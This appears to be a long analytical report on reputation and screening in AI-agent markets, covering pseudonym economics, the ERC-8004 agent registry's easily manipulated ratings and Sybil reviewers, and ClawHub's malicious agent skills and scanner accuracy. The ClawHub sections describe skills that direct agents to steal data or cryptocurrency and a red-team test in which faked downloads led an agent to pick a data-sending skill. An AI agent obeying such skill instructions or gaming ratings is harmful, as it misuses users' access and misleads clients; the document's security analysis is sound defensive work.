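Some sellers abandon a good record. Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) found in *Lost in the Dream* that after the Hansa market was shut down, many sellers started again elsewhere with no link to their past. A long record can help the police as well as buyers. A new name therefore doesn't prove that a seller has cheated, but buyers can't tell which newcomers are hiding a bad record.

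### Why newcomers have to be distrusted

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) explains why honest newcomers suffer when names are free. If buyers trusted newcomers as much as established sellers, a seller could cheat, take a new name and cheat again, unharmed by its bad ratings. Sellers benefit from honesty only if a new name is worth less than an old one with a good record. Because buyers can't tell a returning cheat from an honest newcomer, both have to accept worse treatment at first.

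Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. They prove that no other arrangement can produce much more cooperation in a large population where people meet at random, occasionally make mistakes, and can change names freely.

The size of the dues determines how much theft they can deter. Suppose an established agent earns 10 a period, and income loses a tenth of its value for each period the agent has to wait for it. This is a discount factor of 0.9. Its identity is then worth

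10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100.

If a new identity earns nothing for five periods and 10 a period after that, it is worth 0.9⁵ × 100, or about 59. An agent that cheats and starts again gives up the difference of 41. It also pays any reset cost, such as a registration fee, and forfeits any stake. Cheating therefore pays when

gain from cheating > 41 + reset cost + forfeited stake.

The table shows how the result changes with the length of the wait, when there is no reset cost or stake.

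| Periods without income | Value of a new identity | Cheating pays if it gains more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 |
| 5 | 59 | 41 |
| 10 | 35 | 65 |
| 20 | 12 | 88 |

The last column also shows how much each honest newcomer loses by waiting. If a useful agent costs 50 to develop, a developer would enter a market with a five-period wait but not one with a ten-period wait. Even if newcomers never earned anything, a cheat would lose only 100, so distrust of newcomers alone can't prevent a theft of 150.

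The deterrent is weaker when the market may close. Suppose there is a 10% chance each period that this happens and the agent earns nothing afterwards. An established identity is then worth about 53, a new one about 18, and the loss from starting again falls from 41 to about 34. If agents could take their records to other markets, much of this effect would disappear.

Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives to distrusting newcomers. The market could charge an entry fee and trust newcomers at once, but the fee keeps out people who expect to earn little. Or it could give each person one free pseudonym that they can never replace, so that they could stay anonymous to other traders but not escape a bad record. In an agent market, somebody would have to make sure that each owner got only one pseudonym. Otherwise, owners could use extra pseudonyms for whitewashing and Sybil attacks.

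### When an agent cashes in its reputation

In that example, the possible gain from cheating does not depend on the agent's record, whereas in Gatta and colleagues' model, a better reputation raises both that gain and the future income that cheating puts at risk.

Which of these grows faster depends mainly on the agent's fee. Suppose it earns 5 cents a period on each dollar of business. With a discount factor of 0.9, fees on that dollar are worth 50 cents if the business continues forever. If the agent can steal 60 cents of each dollar, every extra dollar of business makes cheating more attractive. If the fee were 7 cents, the future fees would be worth 70 cents, and a better reputation would make the agent safer. In general, temptation grows with reputation when

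θ × (1 − β) > f,

where θ is the share the agent can steal, β is the discount factor and f is the fee. Clients who bargain the fee down can therefore make a trusted agent more dangerous.

Gatta and colleagues derive this rule for agents whose reputations change very slowly. In numerical tests where reputations changed faster, the rule failed for some agents. They have not checked it against real traders, but Sheep Marketplace's sudden growth and disappearance fit the idea that a rush of business can tempt an operator to steal.

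A market also has to decide what happens to an agent's record after it cheats. In the model, an agent has more reason to cheat if it would keep part of its reputation afterwards than if it would have to start again from the bottom. A lifetime average lets a cheat keep much of its reputation, as it did for the eBay seller with 22,755 positive ratings. The market could instead reset a proven cheat's record to that of a newcomer, or show the theft separately from the average.

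### What a stake adds and what it costs

A stake raises the cost of cheating without making newcomers wait longer. In the example with the five-period wait, a stake of 40 would make cheating unprofitable unless it gained more than 81.

The stake doesn't have to match what the agent could steal, because the agent would also lose its future fees. In one of Gatta and colleagues' numerical tests, agents earned a 6% fee and could steal 70% of the business they handled. With no stake, cheating was profitable for some agents with strong reputations. As the stake rose towards 30% of the business handled, cheating became unprofitable at every level of reputation.

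Honest agents have to tie up this money too. If they could otherwise earn 5% a period on it, a stake of 40 costs them 2 a period, or 20 over the life of the identity. That cuts the value of entering the market from 59 to 39, so the developer who spent 50 on an agent would now stay out. An owner who can't raise 40 is also shut out, however honest the agent is.

A stake can still cost newcomers less than distrust. To deter a theft of 41, a market could make newcomers wait five periods, which costs each of them 41. Or it could let them earn the full 10 from the start but require a stake of 41, which costs each of them about 20. In this example, the stake costs less than the wait as long as the staked money would earn less than 10% a period elsewhere.

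Gatta and colleagues find a similar limit for stakes that grow with an agent's business. With a discount factor of 0.9, if tying up money costs more than 10% a period, a larger stake can make the busiest agents more tempted to cheat. These agents pay for a large stake every period they stay honest, whereas after cheating they would restart with little business and a small stake. In the model, this never makes cheating profitable where it wasn't before, but only because Gatta and colleagues assume that tying up a dollar costs less than the fee on a dollar of business. They leave higher costs to later work.

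A larger stake also lowers honest agents' effort in the model, because it makes extra business less profitable. An agent with a long record works harder than one with a short record, because clients give more weight to its score. But an agent with a high score works less hard, because it gains less from raising that score. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating, and suggest that a market could pay interest on it.

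Somebody also has to hold the stakes. If 1,000 agents each deposit $500 with a market's operators, the operators have another $500,000 they could steal, as Evolution's operators stole their users' money. A program on a blockchain could hold the deposits instead, but it would still need reliable information about which agents had cheated.

Stakes and bad ratings deter an agent from cheating only if clients notice the fraud. An agent with a stake of 40 expects to lose 81 by cheating if clients always notice, but only about 40 if they notice half the time. That is roughly what an agent with no stake would lose if clients always noticed.

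## ERC-8004: a public registry of agents and their ratings

ERC-8004 is a standard for recording AI agents and their ratings on a blockchain, where anyone can read them and no marketplace can delete them. An agent's ratings would outlast the marketplace where it earned them, unlike the ratings of sellers on the dark web market Evolution, which were lost when the market vanished. The designers came from the wallet company MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy. They proposed the standard in August 2025, and it has been live on the Ethereum blockchain since 29 January 2026.

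### What the registries record

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token that shows which blockchain account, or wallet, owns it. The token points to a registration file with the agent's name, a description of what it does and the addresses where other software can reach it. Gatta and colleagues call this a protocol identity rather than an economic one, because it identifies the token and not the business behind it. An owner can therefore whitewash a bad record by registering a new agent, which costs only the transaction fee. An owner can also sell the token with its ratings, so a buyer can acquire a good record without earning it.

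The reputation registry stores each rating as a number with up to two tags, such as "uptime", that show what the number measures. A rating can also link to a file with a comment, details of the task or proof of payment. Any wallet can rate an agent, except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators. A reviewer can revoke their rating, but it stays on the record, marked as revoked.

The validation registry, which is not part of the official deployment, would let an agent ask a named validator to check a particular piece of work and return a score from 0 to 100. The validator might redo the work, putting up a stake that it would lose if it reported dishonestly, or check a proof from a trusted execution environment. A good validator could have caught the error in the planner's contract summary.

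| Registry | On the blockchain | Can be kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Agent's number, owner, payment wallet, location of its file | Name, description, contact addresses |
| Reputation | Rating, tags, reviewer's wallet, whether the reviewer revoked it | Comment, task details, proof of payment |
| Validation | Validator, score, reference to the evidence | The work and the evidence |

ERC-8004 is meant to work alongside Agent2Agent for messages, x402 for payments, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for connecting agents to tools and data. Singh points out that all three assume the client has already decided whom to deal with.

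### From registration to a first rating

Suppose a company has built an agent that reviews contracts.

1. The company registers the agent on Base, a blockchain with lower fees than Ethereum, and receives a numbered token.
2. It publishes a registration file that describes the agent and gives its Agent2Agent address, then records the file's location in the identity registry.
3. It can name a separate wallet to receive payments, after proving that it controls that wallet.
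4. A planning agent finds the file and sees that the contract agent has no ratings. It decides to risk a small job and sends over a contract.
5. The contract agent asks for 50 cents. The planner pays through x402 and receives a summary.
6. The planner submits a rating of 95 with the tag "quality" and links it to a file containing the payment's transaction number.

The next client can see the rating and look up the payment. But the registry would have accepted the same rating if the planner had made up the payment or never hired the agent. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a real rating from the day after the launch. The rating gave agent 14645 a score of 84 and included a comment calling the agent's feedback helpful, but it had no tags or proof of payment.

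*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) originally proposed that an agent, when accepting a job, authorise the client to rate it. The agent could not withdraw this permission later. An early reply in the proposal's forum thread, apparently from one of the designers, explained that agents would otherwise withdraw it after every bad review. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept the permission rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The live version neither requires permission nor limits scores to that range. The permission rule would have protected honest agents from strangers' false complaints, but a dishonest agent could still have authorised its own wallets to praise it.

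### Who had registered by May 2026

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with a rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
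| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Of the 173,473 registered agents, only about 12,000 had a valid file that listed at least one service. This count covers services that owners had declared, whether or not they worked, although the paper's abstract calls them live. ASPERN, a company that analyses blockchain data, later tried to contact 2,579 computers hosting agents and got an answer from 683.

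Many registrations look automated. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created almost half of all agents, and 53% of agents had no registration file. On BSC, tens of thousands of agents shared one description of a trading agent. Bulk registration can be innocent, since some platforms register agents for their users. An account linked to one such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 tokens and passed on all but 66.

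OB-David's separate study, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that about 95% of agents on Ethereum had never had a reviewer as of 9 June. One reader replied that agents might be doing plenty of work that isn't recorded on the blockchain. That could be true of unrated agents, but on Base, 11,800 agents had ratings and no registration file, so clients couldn't use the registry to find out what these agents did or how to hire them.

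### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues argue that an average rating is a useful guide only if it meets four conditions:

- The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A few dishonest ratings cannot move the average very far.
- Each rating reflects a real deal.
- Manipulating the average costs more than the manipulator can gain.

They found that the registry met none of them.

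Reviewers used the rating field for different quantities. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of these recorded an agent's revenue. Comparing only ratings with the same tag does not solve the problem, because reviewers on Ethereum used the tag "review" for both scores out of 5 and scores out of 100. An agent rated 4 out of 5 by one reviewer and 86 out of 100 by another would average 45, even though both were satisfied. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BSC and Base, an agent's score on one blockchain barely predicted its score on the other.

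Hardly any ratings came with evidence of a deal. On Ethereum, 98.7% had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, compared with 99.3% on Base and 100% on BSC. Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the type of payment that x402 uses. About 94% of the reviewers had not, and they wrote 95% of the ratings. Some of these reviewers may have paid in another way or used a free service, so a missing payment does not prove that a rating is fake. But a client reading the registry can't tell which ratings are genuine.

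### The cost of moving an average

The other two conditions concern how easily somebody can change a score. If an agent has n ratings that average m, a single extra rating can move the average to any target τ, provided its value is

(n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would cut its average to zero, and the registry accepts ratings far lower than that.

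A client can protect itself by ignoring ratings outside the range from 0 to 100. The attacker then needs several top ratings to raise an average. If v is the highest rating the client accepts, the number needed is

k = n(τ − m) / (v − τ), rounded up.

Suppose an agent has 10 ratings averaging 85, and clients hire only agents that average at least 90. The attacker then needs k = 10 × 5 / 10 = 5 new ratings of 100. The 10 existing ratings add up to 850 and the five new ones add 500, which gives 1,350 across 15 ratings, an average of exactly 90. If the agent had 1,000 existing ratings, the attacker would need 500 new ones. If it had 10 but clients required an average of 95, the attacker would need 20.

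Most agents have few ratings, so a few more can easily raise their scores to 90. Among ratings that appeared to use a 0–100 scale, the median agent on each blockchain needed one top rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. Lowering a score can be even easier. If an agent has 10 ratings averaging 95, a single zero drops the average to about 86.

The median fee for submitting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base. The five ratings in the example would cost about 28 cents on Ethereum and 1.4 cents on Base. The 500 ratings would cost about $1.35 on Base, whereas one bought Amazon review in the earlier example cost the seller about $19.40. The attacker can submit all the ratings from one wallet, as long as it isn't the owner's, because the registry does not limit how often a wallet can rate the same agent. One reviewer on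 Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

To judge whether manipulating ratings is profitable, Xiong and colleagues looked at agents on Base whose income they could trace. The median agent had received 70 cents, 259 times the cost of a rating. The comparison is rough, because an attacker's incentive depends on the extra profit from a higher score, not on the agent's past income. But if a service costs almost nothing to run, one extra 50-cent sale would pay for about 185 ratings on Base.

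These figures show that manipulation is cheap, but Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether agents with manipulated scores cheated more clients or caused financial losses.

### How many reviewers were Sybils

Someone usually has to send a new wallet some of the blockchain's own currency before it can pay fees. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet back to its first funder. They put wallets B and C in the same group if A first funded B and B first funded C. They flagged reviewers that shared a funder as suspected Sybils, then recalculated agents' scores without those reviewers' ratings.

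| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Share of rated agents left with no rating | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Reviewers in some of the groups clearly acted together. On BSC, one funder financed 20 reviewers that wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings on that blockchain. Most of these reviewers' ratings were exactly 70.

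But a shared funder does not prove shared control. If 100 strangers each buy their first coins from the same exchange and withdraw them to new wallets, the exchange may appear as the first funder of all 100. So would a marketplace that gives each new customer a little currency for fees. Xiong and colleagues excluded funding from smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, but they do not mention excluding exchanges. Tracing money back through several wallets makes false links more likely, because a single exchange at the start could connect many unrelated people.

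On Base, the method flagged 92.6% of the ratings with proof of payment, the same share as for ratings without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues take this as a sign that proof of payment means little, since reviewers can write anything in that field. However, 669 of the ratings with proof of payment cited an x402 payment, and 668 of those payments did go into the escrow account of one marketplace, the Agent Commerce Protocol. The reviewers might have been paying themselves, or they might have been genuine customers whose wallets had a common funder.

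The method can also miss Sybils. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 then made no further transactions. The shared-funder test did not cover these wallets because their money came through a contract. The researchers found them by looking at the contract's operator and the wallets' behaviour.

Reviewers under common control may not be trying to inflate scores. A monitoring service, for example, could use many wallets to test agents and post the results. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings typically raised an agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by about 9 on BSC. A client should still count reviewers under common control as one opinion, even if they are honest.

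The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but evidence that doesn't depend on tracing who funded a wallet also suggests that few agents have many independent reviewers. In counts from October 2026, ASPERN found that ten wallets had written 42% of all 735,701 ratings and that 81% of rated agents had only one reviewer.

### Whether clients can filter the ratings

The designers expected other services to emerge that would judge the reviewers and calculate scores, and never meant clients to rely on a plain average of all ratings. They warned in the 2025 draft that Sybil attacks were possible, and described the registry's contribution as making ratings public in a common format. A client has to specify which reviewers to include when requesting an average from the live registry. Singh says early participants in the discussion thought a single official score would encourage gaming and give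 too much power to whoever calculated it.

Public data make abuse easier to study. Researchers had to watch private Facebook groups to find bought reviews on Amazon, whereas Xiong and colleagues could examine every ERC-8004 rating and trace the money behind it. A client that already trusts a few reviewers could also use an algorithm such as EigenTrust to decide how much weight to give each reviewer.

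Simple filters are easy to beat, though. One participant in the *ERC-8004* forum thread suggested treating a score as meaningful only if it came from more than ten wallets and the ratio of wallets to ratings was above 0.3. An attacker could pass both tests by submitting one rating from each of 11 wallets, which would cost about 3 cents in rating fees on Base.

A better filter would reject those 11 ratings but could not replace them with honest ones. For most rated agents, a client can either trust one unknown reviewer or treat the agent as a newcomer. Xiong and colleagues also found that most of the services the designers expected had not appeared. One exception, Helixa, calculates its own scores for agents on Base, but these help only clients that use Helixa.

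### How the registry could improve

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes:

- Define a standard test of whether an agent is live, and hide agents that fail it.
- Give each tag a fixed unit and range.
- Replace the plain average with one that limits extreme values and the influence of any one reviewer, such as a median with a cap on each reviewer's contribution.
- Require each rating to refer to a verified payment or task, or at least show which ratings do.
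- Make influence more expensive, through a stake that a dishonest reviewer can lose or by giving more weight to reviewers who have paid more.
- Group reviewers by funder or verified identity and cap the influence of each group.

They did not build or test these changes, and some would achieve little alone. Suppose an agent has 10 honest ratings of 85. Five fake ratings of 100 would raise the average to 90, while raising the median above 90 would take ten. On Base, using the median would therefore raise the cost of manipulation from 1.4 cents to 2.7 cents. A median is much harder to manipulate if each extra reviewer is expensive to create.

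Requiring a payment would further raise the cost of fake ratings, but an attacker can pay itself. *Anduin* (2026), which proposes a different reputation system for agent markets, warns that attackers can move money in a circle among their own accounts and lose only the fees. For example, an owner who sends $5 from a second wallet to its own agent still controls the money and gets a genuine receipt to attach to a rating.

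Grouping reviewers by funder would deal with the simplest attacks, but it could also treat 100 customers of an exchange as one person. Verified identities would avoid that mistake, but reviewers would have to pass an entry check. Higher fees could also put off honest reviewers. A rating on Ethereum already costs 5.5 cents, about a fifth of the average payment between programs that Hodge traced.

### What has changed since May

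The registries have kept growing. Singh reported in September that they ran on more than twenty blockchains. ASPERN's October count reached 941,317 registered agents, and 22% of them had a readable registration file. ASPERN may have covered more blockchains than Xiong and colleagues, so comparing the two totals does not give a reliable growth rate.

The validation registry is still missing. According to Singh, the designers withdrew it to rework it with specialists in trusted execution environments, and the official deployment in September did not include it. Clients who want independent checks have to arrange them through separate providers. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026) reports that two more draft standards for agents appeared in October, covering group decisions and ways of finding agents, not ratings.

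The more relevant addition is ERC-8183 (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), an escrow standard that was still a draft in late November. It gives each job a client, a provider and an evaluator. The client deposits the payment and the provider submits the work. The evaluator then approves the work, which releases the payment, or rejects it, which refunds the client. If the evaluator does neither before the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund.

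Crapis and colleagues recommend recording the outcome of each job as an ERC-8004 rating, positive for approved work and neutral or negative for rejected work. Each rating would then refer to a job that somebody had paid for, but one owner could still act as client, provider and evaluator and approve their own work. If the escrow service charged 5%, a fake $10 job would cost the owner 50 cents plus transaction fees, far more than a rating costs on Base today. However, the standard makes that charge optional.

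An evaluator that missed the error in the planner's contract summary would add a good rating to the provider's record. If the evaluator never responded, an honest provider would go unpaid, even though the client might already have the work. The client can also act as its own evaluator, and could then reject good work, take back its money and keep the work.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of security risks in commerce between agents, warns that a provider might also bribe the evaluator or secretly run it. Contributors to the *ERC-8183* forum thread have proposed that evaluators post a stake, and that the system assign them partly at random so that clients can't choose their own. For a contract review, someone would have to check the clauses again to show that an evaluator deserved to lose its stake.

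## ClawHub: screening and rankings in a market for agent add-ons

ClawHub is a public registry of add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. Like ERC-8004, it at first let almost anyone register. In February 2026, after attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious skills, it began screening submissions, so the same market can be compared before and after entry checks. Here, a harmful transaction means installing a skill that steals from the user or misuses the agent.

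### What a skill is and what it can reach

A skill is a folder with a file of plain-language instructions and sometimes a few programs. A skill for scheduling meetings, for example, might explain how to check a calendar and include a program that books a free slot. Koc, Rivera and colleagues explain in *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) that an agent loads the instructions when the skill's description seems to fit the agent's task.

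An OpenClaw agent can also search ClawHub and install a skill itself. The skill can direct the agent to use any access the agent already has, which may include the user's files, email, passwords and command line. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 listings from ClawHub and another marketplace, skillsmp. Half showed signs that the skill could run commands on the computer, and 13% that it could use passwords or other credentials. Most of these skills were harmless. A skill that sends email, for example, needs access to an email account. Broad access is therefore a poor sign of bad intent, but it increases the damage a bad skill can do.

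A skill's developer can list the tools it uses, but the list does not restrict the skill to those tools. In at least one major agent, the list only lets the agent use those tools without asking the user for confirmation. Pandey and colleagues found that about 13% of readable listings declared any tools, and that 88% of ClawHub's declarations understated what the skill could do.

### From open publication to automated scanning

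At first, ClawHub required publishers only to have an account at least a week old on GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to The Hacker News. The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. They posed as useful tools such as cryptocurrency trackers and video summarisers, and all but six appeared to come from one campaign.

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, then let signed-in users report skills, and ClawHub hid any skill with more than three reports. This left the market open to a Sybil attack, since one person with four accounts could hide an honest rival's skill.

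Within days, OpenClaw added automated scanning to ClawHub, Underhill (2026) reported on 9 February in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*. The service, VirusTotal, checks files with about 70 antivirus programs and, in this case, a language model. ClawHub approved skills that VirusTotal judged benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. OpenClaw warned in its announcement that the scans would not catch everything.

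ClawHub also rescanned every active skill daily, far more often than anyone proposes to recertify AI agents. But a scan covers only the files the author submits. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, 99% of the listings that relied on outside software left at least some of it without a fixed version, so that part could change after the scan.

Some malicious skills still got through. In April, Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reported finding both known malicious skills and newer kinds on ClawHub. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the registry between February and May and found five malicious skills that had passed the existing scans and could still be downloaded. Three delivered malware. A fourth gave financial advice but sent users to products through links that earned its publisher a commission, and the fifth drew agents' cryptocurrency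 into a scheme that favoured its operator. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts behind them.

Unit 42 did not say how many skills it examined, so its five cases show that screening was incomplete but do not give a failure rate. Singapore's government agency IMDA notes that Koi is a subsidiary of Palo Alto Networks. The best-known reports from before and after scanning began therefore come from one company, which sells protection against such threats.

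### How accurate the scanners are

Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw's foundation and the chip company NVIDIA, compared three scanners on 67,453 skills as they stood on 31 May.

| Scanner | What it looks for | Skills flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Known malware and suspicious files | 5,225 | 7.7% |
| Static analysis | Dangerous patterns in code and text | 4,434 | 6.6% |
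| SkillSpector | Risky instructions, excessive access, contents that do not match the description | 32,856 | 48.7% |

At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills. For 81.9% of these, only one scanner did so, and all three agreed on just 468.

Much of the 81.9% figure follows from how often each scanner raises a flag, so it does not by itself show that the scanners contradict one another. VirusTotal and static analysis together produced 9,659 flags. Even if each of those had been on a different skill that SkillSpector also flagged, about 71% of flagged skills would still have had only one flag. Cohen's kappa is a better measure of agreement. It is 0 when two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was at most 0.08 for any pair of scanners, so they agreed very little beyond chance.

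To interpret the disagreement, Koc and colleagues compared the scanners' results with ClawHub's own verdict on each skill. A language model, usually GPT-5.5, produced the verdict after reading those results and other information, such as the skill's origin. It classed 61.9% of skills as clean, 37.8% as suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) as malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the malicious skills and SkillSpector only 14. Koc and colleagues take this as a sign that the scanners detect different risks.

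That is plausible, since SkillSpector mainly looks for excessive or undisclosed access. But the same pattern could arise if some of the scanners were often wrong. The verdict can't show which explanation is right, because it depends partly on the scanners' results. Koc and colleagues call the verdict a "silver" standard for this reason, and say they measure agreement rather than accuracy.

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, had people judge the skills instead. On 22 June, 61,990 listings had results from VirusTotal, static analysis and a scanner based on a language model. The three disagreed on 23,702 (38%). To find out which were right, Xiong and Zhang sampled 180 from 276 skills whose current files exactly matched an archived copy from March. Two reviewers with experience in software security read each skill without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed any disagreements.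 They flagged 69 and cleared 111.

The table compares the scanners with the reviewers, using a sample weighted to represent all 276 skills. The first column is each scanner's sensitivity.

| Scanner | Skills flagged by reviewers that the scanner also flagged | Skills cleared by reviewers that the scanner flagged | Scanner's flags that reviewers agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 19% | 67% |
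| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 15% | 51% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 5% | 75% |

Among skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers flagged 24%, so using all three together would still miss many cases.

VirusTotal was built to find malware, but the reviewers flagged any definite concern that deserved a human look, including risks to privacy or money in skills that might be entirely honest. These numbers therefore don't mean that VirusTotal missed three-quarters of all malware. The 276 skills were also unusual because their authors had not updated them since March. The sample excluded skills that ClawHub had already removed by June, so the study may understate how well the scanners catch obvious malware. Still, the study shows that a clean result is weak evidence that a careful reviewer would find no concerns.

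### What false alarms cost honest publishers

Under the original scanning rules, ClawHub left skills judged suspicious available with a warning on their pages and blocked those judged malicious. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub can also hold a publisher's account over severe findings, so that new skills start out hidden, and ban publishers for serious abuse. Honest publishers can ask for a rescan, appeal a ban or upload a corrected version, and ClawHub can lift a hold once it confirms a false alarm. The scanner studies did not measure how long these steps take or how many users a warning drives away.

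False alarms were probably common in the first months of scanning. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected the results for ClawHub's skills around March. VirusTotal failed 36% of the skills it scanned, OpenClaw's own scanner 42%, and a scanner from the technology company Cisco 17%. In mid-February, Koi had looked for malicious skills and put their share at under 8%. Some of the other flagged skills may have had security flaws, but it is unlikely that more than a third of publishers meant harm.

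It is not always clear whether a flag is a false alarm or a fair warning. Koc and colleagues describe a skill for controlling Roku television devices, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer. ClawHub marked it suspicious because it could receive commands through channels that its description did not properly disclose. The author was honest, but users would still have wanted to know about those channels.

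Human review could sort out such cases, but there are too many. At ten minutes each, the 25,504 skills that ClawHub classed as suspicious in May would take one person about two years of full-time work. If the warnings stay on more than a third of listings, though, users may stop paying attention to them. Koc and colleagues cite studies in which engineers routinely ignored warnings from security tools.

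### Faked download counts

Users have little else to judge a skill by. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of listings had no comments and no stars, which users give to skills they like. Listings accumulate downloads more easily, because every download counts whether or not the user was satisfied. In early 2026, ClawHub also used the download count to rank search results.

*Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, shows how much influence a false download count could have. Silverfort published a test skill for managing Outlook email and calendars. As a harmless stand-in for data theft, the skill also sent the user's name and network domain to Silverfort. ClawHub's checks did not identify it as malicious. Silverfort then faked enough downloads to put the skill first in its category. Over the next six days, agents ran it about 3,900 times, in more than 50 cities and at several public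 companies.

One agent could have run the skill many times, so there may have been fewer victims than the 3,900 runs. Silverfort did not publish a matching skill with a genuine count, so the test can't show how many of the runs were due to the ranking. But a new skill from an unknown publisher would normally have started near the bottom of the results.

The test skill also fooled an AI agent. When Silverfort asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks, the agent chose the test skill and said it had the highest score, which depended partly on downloads. This was a single trial, but agents that rely on the same score will tend to make the same mistake. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March, and OpenClaw fixed it within 24 hours.

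Fixing the flaw made the download count harder to fake, but even a genuine count is only weak evidence of safety. In Pandey and colleagues' sample from July and August, 4.6% of the least downloaded ClawHub skills showed signs of malicious intent, compared with 2.0% of the most downloaded. The sample left out the most popular skills and those that nobody used. On skillsmp, which counts stars instead of downloads, there was no trend. Popular skills also tended to have more access, so a bad one could do more damage.

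A high ranking can multiply the harm from a few bad listings, as bought reviews can on Amazon. In Xiong and Zhang's data, skills in the top tenth by downloads averaged about 4,500 downloads, and those in the bottom half averaged about 360. One malicious skill that reaches the top tenth can therefore get about as many downloads as 12 in the bottom half.

### Whether screening reduced harm

Comparing the share of malicious skills before and after February gives different results depending on which counts are used. Besides Koi's audit, *ClawdPwned* examined 2,556 skills in the registry's early days and judged 49 likely to be malicious. Unit 42 cites a third early figure from the security company Bitdefender, which found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed.

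| When | Source | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|
| Early months | *ClawdPwned* | 1.9% |
| Early months | Bitdefender | About 17% |
| Early February | Koi | 11.9% |
| 16 February | Koi | 7.7% (824 of about 10,700) |
| 31 May | ClawHub's own verdicts | 0.3% |
| July and August | Pandey and colleagues | 3.6% |

The share that Pandey and colleagues found is 70% lower than in Koi's first count but nearly double that in *ClawdPwned*. The counts use different definitions. About a third of the threats that Pandey and colleagues found across both marketplaces were hacking tools, which someone might install on purpose. Their figure for ClawHub also fell from 6.3% to 3.6% when they added more listings to the sample, although the market itself hadn't changed.

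Koi made both counts, one before scanning began and one after, but they are only about two weeks apart, and the registry almost quadrupled in that time. Growth alone can lower the share of malicious skills. If all 341 original malicious skills had stayed up and nobody had added another, they would have made up only 0.5% of the 65,175 listings in June.

The scanners changed as well. VirusTotal failed 36% of skills in Holzbauer and colleagues' data from about March but flagged under 8% at the end of May. The two studies may have counted its results differently, but skills are unlikely to have improved that much in under three months. A drop in flags is therefore not evidence that publishers were behaving better.

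A sounder comparison would run the same test on every skill submitted before and after the change, including those that ClawHub later removed. This has become harder because a public archive of ClawHub's skill files went offline between March and June. Even with such a test, researchers would need to separate the effect of scanning from the effects of bans, user reports and attackers moving elsewhere. The table doesn't count thefts or infected computers, so to measure harm, researchers would also need to know how many people installed each malicious skill and what they lost.

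Screening probably prevented some harm, since nobody can download a skill that ClawHub has blocked. Unit 42 also reports that ClawHub has removed the skills from the early campaigns or marked them as malicious. How much harm screening prevented is unknown. A blocked attacker can try again, and under the original rules a new identity required only a GitHub account and a week's wait.

### What ClawHub has changed since

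In June, OpenClaw announced that each new version of a skill would go through all three scanners and receive a verdict before publication. Each skill also gets a "Skill Card" that lists its publisher, its capabilities and the results of the checks. ClawHub verifies this information itself, so the card should be more reliable than an author's own description. Pandey and colleagues later found no mention of a mandatory review before publication in ClawHub's documentation, which leaves some doubt about when the check became compulsory.

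By late November, ClawHub had added a scanner from Tencent and replaced its three verdicts with four: pass, review, warn and malicious. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, each skill also has a separate risk level that reflects how much power it has. A legitimate skill that posts to a user's accounts can now show a medium risk without looking like malware, which should reduce the harm from false alarms. The highest risk level is less helpful because it covers both powerful legitimate skills and skills that show signs of being malicious.

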